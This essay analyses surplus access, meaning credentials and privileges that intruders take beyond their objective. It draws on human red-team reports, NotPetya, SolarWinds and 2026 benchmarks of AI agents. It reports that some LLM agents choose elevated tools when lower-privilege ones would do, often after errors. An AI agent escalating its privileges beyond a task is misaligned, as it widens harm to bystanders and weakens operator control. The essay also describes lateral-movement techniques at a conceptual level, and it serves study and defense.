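# Credentials and privileges that intrusion agents take beyond what the task needs

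## Credentials, privileges and what a task needs

Surplus access is access to computer systems that an intruder gains but does not need for its objective. Someone who breaks into a company network to copy one file may also get the passwords of forty employees, or an administrator account that controls every machine the company owns. Human attackers and self-spreading malware took surplus access long before AI models could operate a computer. It is now also an AI safety concern, because a model with tools can carry out steps of a break-in by itself. Such a model is an *intrusion agent*, whether or not anyone told it to break in. Its *objective* is the result its operator assigned, as the operator stated it.

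An agent may gather extra passwords out of habit, because it cannot tell which one will open the file it needs, or because its operator asked for all of them. The set of passwords taken can look the same in all three cases. Telling the cases apart takes some knowledge of how access works inside an organisation and a definite standard for what a task needs.

### How access works

Before a computer opens a file for someone, it checks who is asking and then what that person may do. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call the first check authentication and define authorization as granting someone access to certain information. A *credential* is anything that passes the identity check: a password, a cryptographic key, a token (a string that a program presents in place of a password), or the session cookie that keeps a browser logged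 in. A *privilege* is something an authenticated identity may do.

Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate privileges with an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may do the same and also print the passenger list for certain flights. A thief who steals the boarding agent's password just to get the list can also cancel bookings. Intruders get some excess access this way, because a password grants all of an account's privileges together.

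Higher-level accounts bundle many more privileges. Organisations that run Windows usually group their users and machines into a domain, where a few servers called domain controllers store the accounts and check logins. A *domain administrator* controls every ordinary machine and user in the domain. Microsoft explains that the Domain Admins group belongs by default to the Administrators group on every computer that joins the domain, and that its members can also change the membership of the domain's other administrative accounts. Groups with more modest names can also have broad privileges. Backup Operators can copy and restore any file on a computer regardless of its permissions, and on domain controllers they can replace parts of the operating system, so Microsoft counts them among the administrators of the domain service.

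Much company software now runs on Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs in sealed packages called containers across a group of machines called a cluster. The *cluster administrator* is the counterpart of the domain administrator. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes the role as super-user access "to perform any action on any resource". One built-in group has even more power. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, its members bypass all permission checks, and removing their role assignments does not change that.

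Cloud keys are credentials that programs use to reach rented storage, databases and servers. A copied key often works from any computer on the internet, and it gives access to whatever its owner allowed, which may be one folder or a whole company's data.

Whoever holds a signing key can create new credentials in other people's names without stealing a password, because many systems accept a token or certificate if it carries a cryptographic signature that only that key can produce. Some administrative rights have a similar effect. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a user who can request and approve certain certificates can create one under any name, including that of one of the cluster's own components, and another right lets its holder issue tokens for existing accounts. Counting stolen credentials is almost meaningless once a signing key is among them, because that one key can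 produce many more.

### Why one credential leads to the next

Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. Checking the file's list of permitted users is not enough to answer this, because O'Hara may be missing from the list but have the right to edit it, or lack that right but be able to change who may edit it, and so on upward. An identity can therefore gain access to more than it can currently open.

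Stored credentials add a second kind of chain, which Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) call an identity snowball in *Heat-ray*. They explain it with Kerberos, a widely used login service. When Alice types her password in the morning, her computer exchanges it for a ticket. It stores the ticket and presents it whenever she needs something from another machine, so she doesn't have to retype her password. An intruder who takes over Alice's computer can use the ticket too. If Alice has administrator rights on twenty other machines, the intruder can probably take those over, and each may hold the tickets of whoever has logged in there. Moving from one compromised machine or account to others in this way is *lateral movement*. It is also *privilege escalation* when the next identity has more rights than the one the intruder started with. All of this uses Kerberos tickets as designed, without exploiting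 a flaw in Kerberos.

Dunagan and colleagues studied how far an attacker could spread from one machine in an organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. They used eight and a half days of login records from March 2007, along with group memberships and administrator rights, to map which machines, accounts and groups could control which others. Of 1,000 randomly chosen machines on which somebody had logged in, 981 led to more than 1,000 other machines. In a version that favoured the defender, where every ticket disappeared right after login, the median starting machine still led to over 700 others within a day.

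These figures were calculated from a map of the network, without an actual attack. Firewalls would have blocked some of the paths, and we cannot infer from a single network in 2007 how a company's network looks today. The same study indicates that the snowball depends on how people run a network. After ten rounds of changes to group rights, automated scripts and where powerful accounts log in, only 41 machines in 1,000 led to more than 1,000 others. But the mechanism applies to other networks too. An intruder after one machine may need only a few hops, and at every hop it passes credentials that lead elsewhere.

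Programs, like people, leave credentials where others can find them. A Kubernetes cluster stores its passwords and tokens in objects called Secrets. The standard read-only role cannot see them, because anyone who reads them could act as other accounts, which the Kubernetes documentation calls "a form of privilege escalation". Permission to start a new program also implicitly grants the privileges of other accounts, because the program can run under any service account in its part of the cluster.

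Ordinary business data can also contain credentials, because people paste keys and passwords into it. In August 2025 a hacking group that investigators track as UNC6395 used stolen tokens for Salesloft Drift, a chatbot add-on, to export data from companies' Salesforce accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported that the hackers then searched the exports for secrets that might open other systems, including Amazon cloud keys. One supplier's tokens gave the hackers access to the records of hundreds of customers (SecurityWeek, *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign*, 2025), and those records may have contained keys to systems unrelated to Drift or Salesforce.

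### What the objective required

Security engineers have an old rule against such chains. De Capitani di Vimercati (2011), in *Least Privilege*, quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's wording that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". NIST, the US standards institute, likewise limits access to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks" in its glossary entry *least privilege*. Both definitions address a system's owner, who decides what access to grant, whereas surplus access concerns what an intruder takes without any right to it. Still, both ideas rely on a minimum, and De Capitani di Vimercati points out that it may be difficult to determine the least that a user or program will ever need.

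*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the minimum a task needs. The paper is about a mandatory access control system, which enforces fixed rules on what AI agents may do. For a user's request *q*, *T_q* is the smallest set of actions that fulfils the request. An action is a call to a tool or a message to another agent, including its exact arguments. An agent that takes any action outside *T_q* has exceeded what the request needed. Ji and colleagues call every such action privilege escalation, which is broader than the usual sense of gaining more rights than one began with. The definition can be extended from actions to access, so that access is surplus if no action in *T_q* depends on it.

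A task may have more than one minimal set of credentials and privileges. If either of two accounts can open a file, neither is indispensable, but an intruder still needs one of them. It is therefore fair to compare what the intruder took with what the route that worked required.

The other, deeper difficulty is that *T_q* is, in the words of Ji and colleagues, "oracle-defined and often not known in advance". An oracle here is an imagined judge who already knows the answer, and an intruder in an unfamiliar network lacks that knowledge. Need can therefore be judged in two ways. In hindsight, the objective required only the access along the route that worked, and everything else is surplus. Before the route is known, a credential is worth taking if it has a fair chance of being the one that works, even if it later proves surplus.

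The two judgements can differ widely. Suppose an intruder finds forty passwords, and each has an independent 5% chance of opening the target. The probability that all forty fail is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so an intruder who takes them all has about an 87% chance that at least one works.

A second intruder takes one password, tries it, and takes another only if it fails. Its chance of success is again 87%, because it will go through all forty if necessary, but it usually stops sooner. It always takes the first password, takes the second with probability 0.95, the third with probability 0.95², and so on, for an average of (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) / 0.05, or 17.4 passwords. In the runs that succeed, it takes 14.1 on average, about thirteen of which do not open the target.

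A third intruder knows which account has the file. It takes one.

In hindsight, each of the three intruders needed only one password. Judged beforehand, the second did nothing excessive, even though it typically ends up with a dozen or so useless passwords, because each was as likely to work as the next. The first took on average 22.6 more passwords than the second and was no more likely to succeed. This may be excess, but there are innocent explanations. The forty passwords may sit in one file, so the intruder can't copy one without the rest, or it may expect to lose access before it can return. If the third intruder took the other thirty-nine passwords knowing that it already had the right one, uncertainty about the target could not explain it.

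Real passwords don't fit this formula exactly. A competent intruder uses the account names to guess which passwords are most likely to work and tries those first. The chances also aren't independent. If all forty passwords come from one outdated backup, they may well fail together, and taking many of them then improves the odds much less than the formula suggests.

### Four classes of access

Every credential or privilege an intruder takes fits into one of four classes. Access counts as taken once the intruder holds the credential or starts using the privilege. Tickets it leaves unread on a machine it has entered do not count.

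*Access the operator ordered* is part of the objective. Domain administrator rights belong here if the operator told the intruder to obtain them, however dangerous they are. *Access on the route* is access that the intruder used to reach the target. *Access tried as a possible route* is access that the intruder tested for the same purpose but that did not lead to the target. *Access held without use* is access that the intruder kept but never tried. An item that fits more than one class belongs to the first it fits, in the order given here.

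The forty passwords sort as follows, with averages over the runs in which some password opens the target.

| Intruder | Ordered | On the route | Tried | Held without use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes all forty, then tries them until one works | 0 | 1 | 13.1 | 25.9 |
| Takes and tries one at a time | 0 | 1 | 13.1 | 0 |
| Knows the right account | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has orders to collect all forty | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

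In hindsight, the task needed neither the intruder's failed attempts nor the access it held but never used. Only the unused access raises real doubt about whether the intruder was still searching, and even then it matters when the run ended. If defenders cut an intruder off at the third of forty passwords, it may have been about to try the other thirty-seven.

Whether stolen credentials exceed what a task needs can depend on the operator's instruction. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that UNC6395 carried out the Salesforce thefts mainly to harvest credentials, so the cloud keys it took were the objective. If an agent had searched the same records for one customer's address and taken the same keys, they would have been surplus access.

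The four classes describe how access relates to the objective, but not how much harm it could do. A useful measure of that is *collateral reach*, the systems and people outside the objective that an intruder could affect with its access. The NotPetya malware of 2017 and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 are the standard warnings of how such reach can affect bystanders. A domain administrator account that an intruder used to read one file belongs on the route, but reading the file requires almost none of the account's power. Any account of a case therefore has to give both the class and the reach. Using access for an unrelated purpose would fall outside the four classes and would be a more serious finding than an unused password.

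### What would show a habit

Unused credentials are weak evidence that an agent habitually takes more access than it needs, because it may have collected them out of uncertainty or convenience. The evidence is stronger when the agent can see an easier route that is open and that the operator permits, but takes further access anyway. If an agent does this repeatedly across different tasks, it is fair to call it a habit.

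In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind for everyday office and technical work. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios gives an agent six tools, three with ordinary rights and three with elevated ones, and any of the six can finish the job alone. In one scenario, the agent must record that an employee has a new manager, and it can either use the normal personnel forms or overwrite the company database directly. A choice counts as over-privileged if a sufficient tool with lower privilege remains untried at that step. This rule assesses need at each step without requiring knowledge of how the run will end, so it suits the agent's position better than a minimal set drawn up afterwards.

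Six of the eleven models tested made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open-weight model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. No adversary was steering the models, which counts against the assumption behind Ji and colleagues' defence that agents exceed their needs only when hostile input prompts them.

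Much of this behaviour was a response to errors, however. Yang and colleagues had the ordinary tools return temporary errors. GPT-5.2 chose an elevated tool immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the scenarios on eight models and, for three small ones, added a version without errors. Qwen3-8B used an elevated tool in 8.1% of scenarios without errors, against 56.6% when the ordinary tools failed at first. For a larger Qwen model, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. Llama-3.1-8B picked an elevated tool as its first choice in 12.9% of scenarios, with or without errors. This is closer to a habit in the strict sense, but the figure is uncertain because Yang and colleagues had measured 55.9% for the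 same model under somewhat different conditions.

The result also depends heavily on when a route counts as closed. Kimi K2.5 used an elevated tool before trying all three ordinary ones in 18.0% of Parkinson and colleagues' scenarios, and used one at some point in 87.3%. Most of the difference comes from runs in which the model tried each ordinary tool once, got an error each time, and then escalated, although a second attempt at any of them would have worked. The ordinary route was still open, but the model had received only errors from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to the same three errors by stopping and reporting the failure. It escalated before trying all three ordinary tools in only 1.5% of scenarios, and it finished only about a fifth of the jobs.

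A system prompt telling Qwen3.5-397B to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before escalating also cut its rate of early escalation from 38.4% to 9.9%. The size of this drop suggests that early escalation is more a default than a fixed drive, though it doesn't explain why agents seek access at all.

These percentages don't apply to break-ins, because the agents were choosing among tools they were already authorised to use, in simulations, and the models are no longer the strongest available. But an investigator of a break-in must establish the same facts: what the operator asked for and allowed, which easier routes were open, whether the agent had seen them, and whether they had already failed. A permitted route is one within the operator's limits if the operator ordered the break-in, or one the agent already had the right to use if nobody ordered it.

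The investigator also needs to know when the agent could have taken access but didn't. How to interpret the theft of forty passwords depends on whether the agent found only those forty or left four hundred others untouched.

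## Human red teams and domain administrator rights

Companies have long hired people to break into their networks, and these testers often finish with far more access than they would need to reach one file or database. They are a useful baseline for intrusion agents because some have published what they were asked to do and what they took. SpecterOps' *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026) distinguishes penetration testing from red teaming. Penetration testers look for weaknesses and exploit them without trying to hide. A red team also tries to avoid being noticed, and the defenders don't know it is coming, because the client wants to learn whether its staff would catch a real intruder. In both jobs, written rules of engagement limit what the testers may touch, take and keep.

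### How domain administrator became the prize

Many penetration testers have treated obtaining domain administrator rights as a goal in itself. NetSPI's *Internal Penetration Testing*, a guide from a testing company, names finding sensitive information and obtaining those rights as the two main objectives of a penetration test. LevelBlue's *Top Five Ways SpiderLabs Got Domain Admin on Your Internal Network* lists the quickest routes to those rights and mentions how clients react when testers obtain them within a day.

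Domain administrator rights are an appealing goal for red teams because testers can pursue them at almost any company that runs Windows, without learning what the business does. The result is also hard to dispute, and a client who sees that testers control every machine will probably read the rest of the report.

In SpecterOps' *Episode 13* (2026), a podcast with the three creators of the mapping tool BloodHound, Andy Robbins recalls that a company's Windows machines often used to share one local administrator password, so a tester who took over one machine could usually take over nearly all of them. When Microsoft released a tool that gives each machine its own password, Robbins thought penetration testing was finished.

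Testers instead used other people's accounts, carrying out by hand the identity snowball attack described in the Heat-ray study. Will Schroeder, another of the creators, says some people called this the credential shuffle. He remembers spending days or even a couple of weeks on chains of eight or ten hops.

Robbins then wrote a script to do the searching, using records of group memberships and logins and a standard shortest-path algorithm. Robbins wanted it to "show me a path from the computer I'm on to a domain admin". The idea grew into BloodHound, which Robbins, Vazarkar and Schroeder released in 2016. Their *Six Degrees of Domain Admin* (2016) described how testers without such a tool gathered credentials, moved on and repeated the process. These testers saw their whole route only when they had finished, even though a shorter one might have been available throughout.

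A map like this can reduce surplus access, since a tester who knows the next hop needs only the credential for it. But BloodHound mapped control over accounts and machines, so it could lead a tester to a domain administrator without showing which server had the customer records. Rohan Vazarkar, the third creator, says that in the early days the tool made the team "very lazy in some aspects". Risky Business' *Six degrees of Domain Admin* (2023) describes it as a standard part of the red-team toolkit.

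### The objection to total control as a goal

SANS, which trains security professionals, says in a course description that many security tests and red teams aim for domain administrator (DA) rights. It calls this aim misguided, writing that "DA is a tool, not a destination," and says a test can be valuable even if the testers never get those rights.

SpecterOps, where Robbins went on to work and which now develops BloodHound, takes the same position. Its *How to Set Red Team Objectives that Produce Value* (2026) gives "Obtain domain administrator credentials" as an example of a weak objective. A stronger one is to find out whether an attacker with an ordinary office workstation could reach confidential customer data. The company argues that domain administrator rights are one path to the data, that the data is often reachable without them, and that a team told to take that path may miss the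 others. A client who learns only that testers gained control of the domain also doesn't learn which of its assets were at risk.

A company may still reasonably want to know whether an intruder could take over its whole domain. SpecterOps itself lists "tier-zero administrative control", meaning control of the accounts and servers that govern all the others, among the high-value targets a client might choose. The practical disagreement is over who makes that choice. Domain administrator rights are part of the task if the client asks for them, but they need some other justification if the client asks about a payroll database and the testers take the domain because that is customary.

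There is little solid evidence on how often testers succeed. LevelBlue sells security tests, and a list of its quickest successes leaves out the failures. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs red teams for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, comes closer to giving a frequency. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes gaining access to Active Directory, the Windows system behind a domain, as "not unusual for most of CISA's Red Team engagements". This is a judgement from experience rather than a count of engagements. CISA's teams gained control of the domain in all five assessments discussed below, but CISA chooses which assessments to publish, and does so to persuade other organisations to fix the same weaknesses.

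### Control of the domain without the target

In 2022 a CISA red team spent three months attacking a large infrastructure organisation with sites across the United States. The team's goal was to reach two sensitive business systems. The organisation's trusted agents, the few employees who knew about the test, chose the systems. CISA (2023) describes the access the team gained in enough detail to sort it item by item.

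| Access, in the order taken | What it opened | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' workstations, through deceptive emails | A view of the company's accounts and groups, then administrator rights on a shared server | Tried |
| The shared server | Stored credentials of everyone logged in to it | Tried, at least in part |
| The domain controller's ticket, then a ticket-forging key and the password hashes of several administrators | The ability to act as any account in the main site's domain | Tried, at least in part |
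| A server administrator's password vault | Passwords for internal websites, firewalls, remote-access points and a second vault | Held without use, as far as CISA reports |
| Administrator rights in the software that manages employees' devices | Full control of every workstation connected to it | Tried |
| Passwords on the workstations of staff near one target | Login attempts at that target | Tried |

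The red team reached neither system. A multifactor authentication prompt stopped it at one. It had a plan for reaching the other that CISA considered workable, but the first phase of the assessment ended before the team could carry it out. The organisation kept both systems on separate networks, and administrator rights on the Windows domain were not enough to cross into them.

The team never reached a target, so none of its access counts as on the route. All the access it used in trying to reach one, including the domain takeover, counts as tried as a possible route. There is also no successful route from which to work out, in hindsight, the minimum access needed. The takeover did help the team search, though: it used forged tickets to move between sites, and at the site with one of the targets, only domain controllers could cross between two parts of the network.

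The password vault is harder to classify. CISA describes no use of the firewall or remote-access passwords, so they count as held without use. They might have become useful in a longer assessment, but the same is true of nearly any password in a company.

In the assessment's second phase, the team provoked the defenders to see whether they would react. Two of the thirteen exercises in this phase required accounts that the team had already compromised, one belonging to a workstation administrator and the other to a domain administrator. An investigator who examined only the first phase might classify a spare administrator account as unused, although the testers had a planned and authorised use for it.

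The team gained much more access than it used. The device-management software gave it full control of every connected workstation, but it used the software to enter only three and restored the original permissions afterwards. The forging key would have been more dangerous if a real attacker had taken it. The organisation had not changed the password behind the key for more than a decade, and CISA warned that a thief could use such a key to get into the domain years after stealing it.

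### Sensitive systems without the domain

*Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes how CISA's team had more success at another critical infrastructure organisation. The team again sought access to sensitive business systems. After its phishing emails failed, it got in through a backdoor that an outside tester had probably left on a web server during an earlier security programme.

From the web server, the team reached a shared drive with the home folders of hundreds of Linux users. It searched all of them and took 61 private login keys and a file containing a working password for the Windows domain. Two of the accounts the keys opened had full control of hundreds of servers. The team then took over a management server and used another key it found there to get into six sensitive systems. CISA does not describe the team using Windows administrator rights on this route.

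About two weeks after getting in, the team also took over a Windows domain controller, this time with a certificate from the same shared drive. It collected the password hashes of several kinds of administrator and the domain's ticket-forging key. These credentials were surplus for the six systems the team could reach through Linux. But the trusted agents later named more targets, including a set of Windows workstations that administrators used on restricted networks. The team used the domain credentials to reach those workstations, so the credentials were on the route for that part of the job. The same credential can therefore belong to different classes for different targets, and an investigator needs to know when the operator assigned each target.

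The 61 keys raise the same problem as the forty passwords in the previous section. They were in folders on one drive, and because the team could not know which would lead to a sensitive system, copying them all was the obvious thing to do. Some were on the team's route to such systems. The team may never have tried others, but that would be weak evidence of its motives.

The trusted agents also pointed the team to a network of industrial equipment. The team found no path to the network, but it tried credentials from an employee's folder as a possible route and reached a screen that displayed the equipment's status. It went no further because little time was left.

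Removing surplus access can disrupt an organisation even if the access did no harm. CISA notes that in a real break-in, the organisation would have had to shut down the compromised management server. The shutdown would have interrupted hundreds of systems, whether or not the intruder had touched them.

### When the domain is the objective

CISA (2024) describes a test of a US federal agency in which the team's stated goal was to compromise the domain and find paths from it to other networks. The team had therefore been told to take full control of the domain, but a reader who saw only the list of stolen credentials could easily conclude that it had taken more access than the task needed.

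Some of the collection still went beyond the order. For each kind of role, such as server administrator or workstation administrator, the team took several backup accounts in case the defenders locked the one it was using. It did so because it expected to lose access, not out of habit or uncertainty about the target. Any backup it never needed counts as access held without use.

The agency's domain was also connected to partner organisations. The team used these connections to move through one partner's domain and into a machine at a second partner. A weak password and an old trust relationship had exposed staff and systems at an organisation that was not the test's main subject.

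### What holds testers back

Fear of detection does not reliably limit surplus access. It can make a red team careful about each step, but it can also lead the team to take more access, as it did with the backup accounts at the federal agency. At the infrastructure organisation with the 61 keys, defenders removed the team from all but four machines, and the team needed time to rebuild its access. The red team and the trusted agents later decided that the defenders would stand down so the test could continue.

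Two assessments that CISA ran at the same time and published in August 2026 give a cleaner comparison. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), defenders at a water company isolated the affected machines within 10, 2 and 20 minutes, while nobody at a government services organisation responded. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the red team still took full control of both domains. After taking control of the government organisation's domain, the team found more credentials, including plain-text passwords and Amazon cloud keys with no expiry date. Cloud keys can open systems that the domain doesn't govern, so a team with full control of a domain can still gain further access.

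Time is a firmer limit. The 2022 attempt on one of the business systems ended because time ran out, and the other team ran out of time at the equipment screen. SpecterOps sets a single primary objective for each engagement partly because a team with several has to decide during the engagement how to divide its limited time. But a deadline doesn't always reduce what testers take, because copying every key on a drive is quicker than working out which one matters.

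A tester's permission covers only the client's systems, and breaking into anyone else's without permission is normally a crime. CISA has legal authority to test federal agencies with or without notice, which helps explain how its team could continue into a partner's network. The agency says that ordinary assessments rarely test paths between organizations, partly because of network ownership and legal agreements. A commercial tester who found the same connection would normally have to stop and ask for permission.

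Rules of engagement cover the remaining questions, including how testers store the credentials they capture, whom they tell, and when they destroy their copies. CISA's practice addresses many of these. In the test with the 61 keys, the team encrypted data in transit and kept stored data behind a private connection that required a second proof of identity. It reported the backdoor to the trusted agents immediately. At the federal agency, the team also promptly reported the flaw it had used to get in. The agency took more than two weeks to install the available fix, and an unknown outsider exploited the same flaw.

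The leftover backdoor shows why testers need to clean up. Someone authorised to test the server had apparently left it there, and the next intruder used it. Captured passwords carry a similar risk if testers keep them. Deleting the copies helps, but the client has to trust that the testers found them all. Replacing the credential makes every copy useless, including any a criminal took earlier. To replace a domain's ticket-forging key, CISA says the organisation must change the underlying password twice.

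These restraints apply only in part to an AI agent. An agent may have a time or spending limit, but it can read and test sixty keys quickly, so the limit may prevent less credential collection than the length of a human's working day would. The risk of detection affects its choices if getting caught would end the run or if its operator has told it to stay hidden. It can't be prosecuted, so the legal risk falls on the people who run it, and any caution it has about the law must come from its training or instructions.

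The intrusion agent's instructions also have to include the rules of engagement and a way to reach a trusted agent when the rules don't cover a case. If the operator records everything the intrusion agent reads, the record will include each password it opens, so destroying captured credentials also requires someone with access to the record to delete those copies.

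## NotPetya and SolarWinds: what extra access did to bystanders

The US government attributes both NotPetya and the SolarWinds campaign to Russia. NotPetya was self-spreading malware that destroyed data on computers around the world in June 2017. In the SolarWinds campaign, which came to light in December 2020, spies hid a backdoor in software that thousands of organisations used. Neither operation involved AI agents. Both began with a tampered update from a trusted supplier, which gave the intruders a way into organisations they probably had no interest in. No rules of engagement protected these bystanders. NotPetya wrecked the networks of many bystanders it reached, while the SolarWinds spies left most of theirs alone.

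### How NotPetya infected patched machines

Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) reports that NotPetya's operators delivered it through the update service of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian company whose finance program is popular in Ukraine and Russia. More than 12,500 machines in Ukraine encountered the malware, and infections followed in 64 other countries (Microsoft, 2017). The malware demanded a ransom but had no working way to restore victims' files.

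NotPetya spread inside a network by exploiting a flaw in Windows file sharing, which Microsoft had patched in March 2017, and by stealing credentials. Columbia SIPA (2022) traces the exploit to the US National Security Agency, from which it was stolen. According to Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* (2018), the malware impersonated any account with an active session on an infected machine, including those of administrators and background programs, and used those accounts to run itself on other machines.

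Fully patched machines accepted NotPetya's logins because the accounts it used had the right to log in, and patches repair flaws without blocking valid logins. NotPetya automated every step of the identity snowball described in the Heat-ray study. It could not impersonate an administrator who had no session open on any infected machine.

Stolen credentials can let malware spread well beyond the machines it can exploit directly. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines in one Windows domain, and 50 of them are unpatched. Malware that relies on the exploit alone can reach only those 50. If one of them holds a usable domain administrator credential, the malware can use it to log in to the other 950 too.

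Further patching makes a total loss less likely, but if one happens, the company still loses everything. Suppose each unpatched machine has an independent 2% chance of holding such a credential. The chance that at least one of the 50 does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the company patches another 40 machines, the exploit alone reaches only 10, and the chance of losing everything drops to about 18%. As with the forty passwords, the chances in a real network aren't independent, because the same few administrators tend to log in everywhere.

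*EternalGlue part one* (Whitehouse, 2017) explains that a company asked the security firm NCC Group to rebuild NotPetya without the destructive part, so that it could measure what the original would have done. *EternalGlue revisited* (Brough) describes the first live run, on an isolated engineering network of 107 machines. The program started on one machine with low privileges, found three unpatched machines and took full control of them. Within ten minutes it had used stolen credentials to spread through the whole department's network, and two minutes later it infected the domain controller. It had infected all 107 machines by the time the client stopped the test after 45 minutes.

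In the second run, on the company's main network, a security setting held the program back until it found a misconfigured software development network, where it took over more than 200 machines in 15 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the test worked only after several attempts, and partly because one account had what the testers called "God rights". So some networks will stop such a program from spreading from a few machines to all of them.

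Microsoft found that most of the NotPetya spread it investigated came from impersonation. It cites an organisation that had patched 97% of its machines and was still infected throughout.

### What Maersk lost

The Danish shipping company Maersk operated nearly one-fifth of the world's shipping capacity, according to Columbia SIPA. Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms* reports that the infection began with a user in Maersk's office in Odessa, Ukraine. Powell, Maersk's security chief, said NotPetya did most of the damage within seven minutes.

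Powell put the loss at 49,000 laptops and more than 1,000 applications. CIO Dive reported somewhat different figures from Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who said the company reinstalled more than 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job that would normally take six months. Shipping volume fell by 20% during that time.

The worst gap in Maersk's backups was the domain controllers. TimeMachineGo's *Sobering Account of the NotPetya Cyberattack* (2018) quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg, who reported that staff found recent backups of almost all the individual servers but none of the roughly 150 domain controllers. The controllers copied their data to one another so that, in theory, any of them could stand in for the rest, but this doesn't help when malware can reach them all.

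Some victims also lost access to systems that NotPetya never touched. Microsoft describes organisations whose cloud email was working but whose staff couldn't log in, because logins depended on a Windows domain that was down. Others had kept their recovery instructions on servers that NotPetya had destroyed. The potential collateral damage therefore includes both the machines an intruder can harm and whatever depends on them.

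Fortune (2018) reported that Maersk said it had to spend up to $300 million because of NotPetya. The White House estimated the losses of all victims at $10 billion. A list of large victims carried by Zinio, a digital magazine shop, includes $870 million for the drug company Merck and $400 million for the delivery company FedEx. The six companies on the list lost about $2.3 billion together, so other victims account for more than three-quarters of the White House estimate.

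How to classify the stolen credentials depends on orders that the operators have never made public. If they wanted to destroy every machine the malware could reach, the accounts it used successfully were on the route to that objective. If they wanted to damage Ukraine, the accounts it used to spread through Maersk's offices in other countries did not serve that objective, and its use of them falls outside the four classes. Microsoft considered it unclear whether anyone had intended so wide an impact.

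### SolarWinds: thousands of backdoors, fewer than 100 victims

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Officers of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, broke into the system that builds Orion and added a backdoor to versions released between March and June 2020. Monitoring software is useful to an intruder because it often stores credentials for the machines it monitors.

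SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* says that up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version and estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. Not every customer who downloaded it was exposed, because some never installed it and others installed it on servers with no internet connection, where the backdoor couldn't contact its operators.

SolarWinds had an interest in a low count, but other evidence also supports one. CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), issued with other agencies in January, said that the intruders had gone further at "a much smaller number" of the 18,000, including fewer than ten federal agencies identified by then. The security company Netresec's *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified* uses records of the backdoor's internet traffic to identify 23 targeted organisations, and stresses that the intruders never targeted most of those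 that installed the update.

The operators could choose which victims to pursue because the backdoor did little at first. It sent them the name of the organisation's Windows domain and waited until they activated it or permanently disabled it. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020), in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*, suggest that the operators disabled it when a victim did not interest them or when they had finished there. Netresec's *Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor* reproduces the messages from one company that the intruders passed over. Its backdoor was waiting for commands on 4 July 2020, and on 7 July the operators sent the command to stop.

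The attackers had also stopped adding the backdoor to new versions of Orion in June. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) suggests that by then they may have reached enough interesting targets and moved on to working by hand inside selected networks.

Alperovitch and Ward (2021), in *How Should the U.S. Respond to the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Hacks?*, say the spies sent the off switch to 99% of their potential victims. That can't be 99% of all 18,000 downloads, because a backdoor with no internet connection couldn't receive the command. They doubt that kindness was a motive. An intruder active in fewer networks is less likely to be noticed, and by some estimates the spies kept their access to the chosen networks for nearly nine months.

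In the four-way sort, a backdoor that the operators examined and then switched off counts as access tried as a possible route, and one that they left waiting counts as access held without use. Neither is much evidence of habit, because a software update goes to every customer. The operators could not limit it to their targets, just as an intruder who copies a file of forty passwords cannot take only one. They then gave up most of the surplus access, which is less common and reduced their collateral reach.

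### The cost of access that nobody used

Victims still had to pay for a clean-up despite the off switch. In *Emergency Directive 21-01*, CISA at first told federal agencies to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised, and to reset every credential that Orion used or stored. In January 2021 CISA replaced this with rules for three categories of network. Category 1 networks had never run an affected version. Category 2 networks had run one but showed no sign that the intruders had gone beyond the backdoor's first signals. Category 3 networks showed evidence that the intruders had gone further.

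An agency in Category 2 still had to carry out a forensic investigation and tell CISA how it had ruled out further activity. If it wanted to use Orion again, it had to rebuild the whole installation and reset the credentials of every account Orion had ever used. As far as anyone could tell, the intruders had not taken those credentials, but the agency had to replace them because the intruders could have taken them.

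The work was much heavier in Category 3. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* tells agencies to disconnect the network from the internet, replace the key that can be used to forge the domain's login tickets, rebuild altered machines and change every password in the domain. SoS-VO's *CISA* says the disconnection lasts three to five days. If an agency can't confirm that all the account activity was harmless, it must assume that the intruders hold the most powerful credential on the Orion server. The guidance also treats all machines that share any account credentials with Orion, or that trust the same logins, as one network. The scale of the investigation therefore depends on what the intruders could have reached, unless someone can prove what they actually took.

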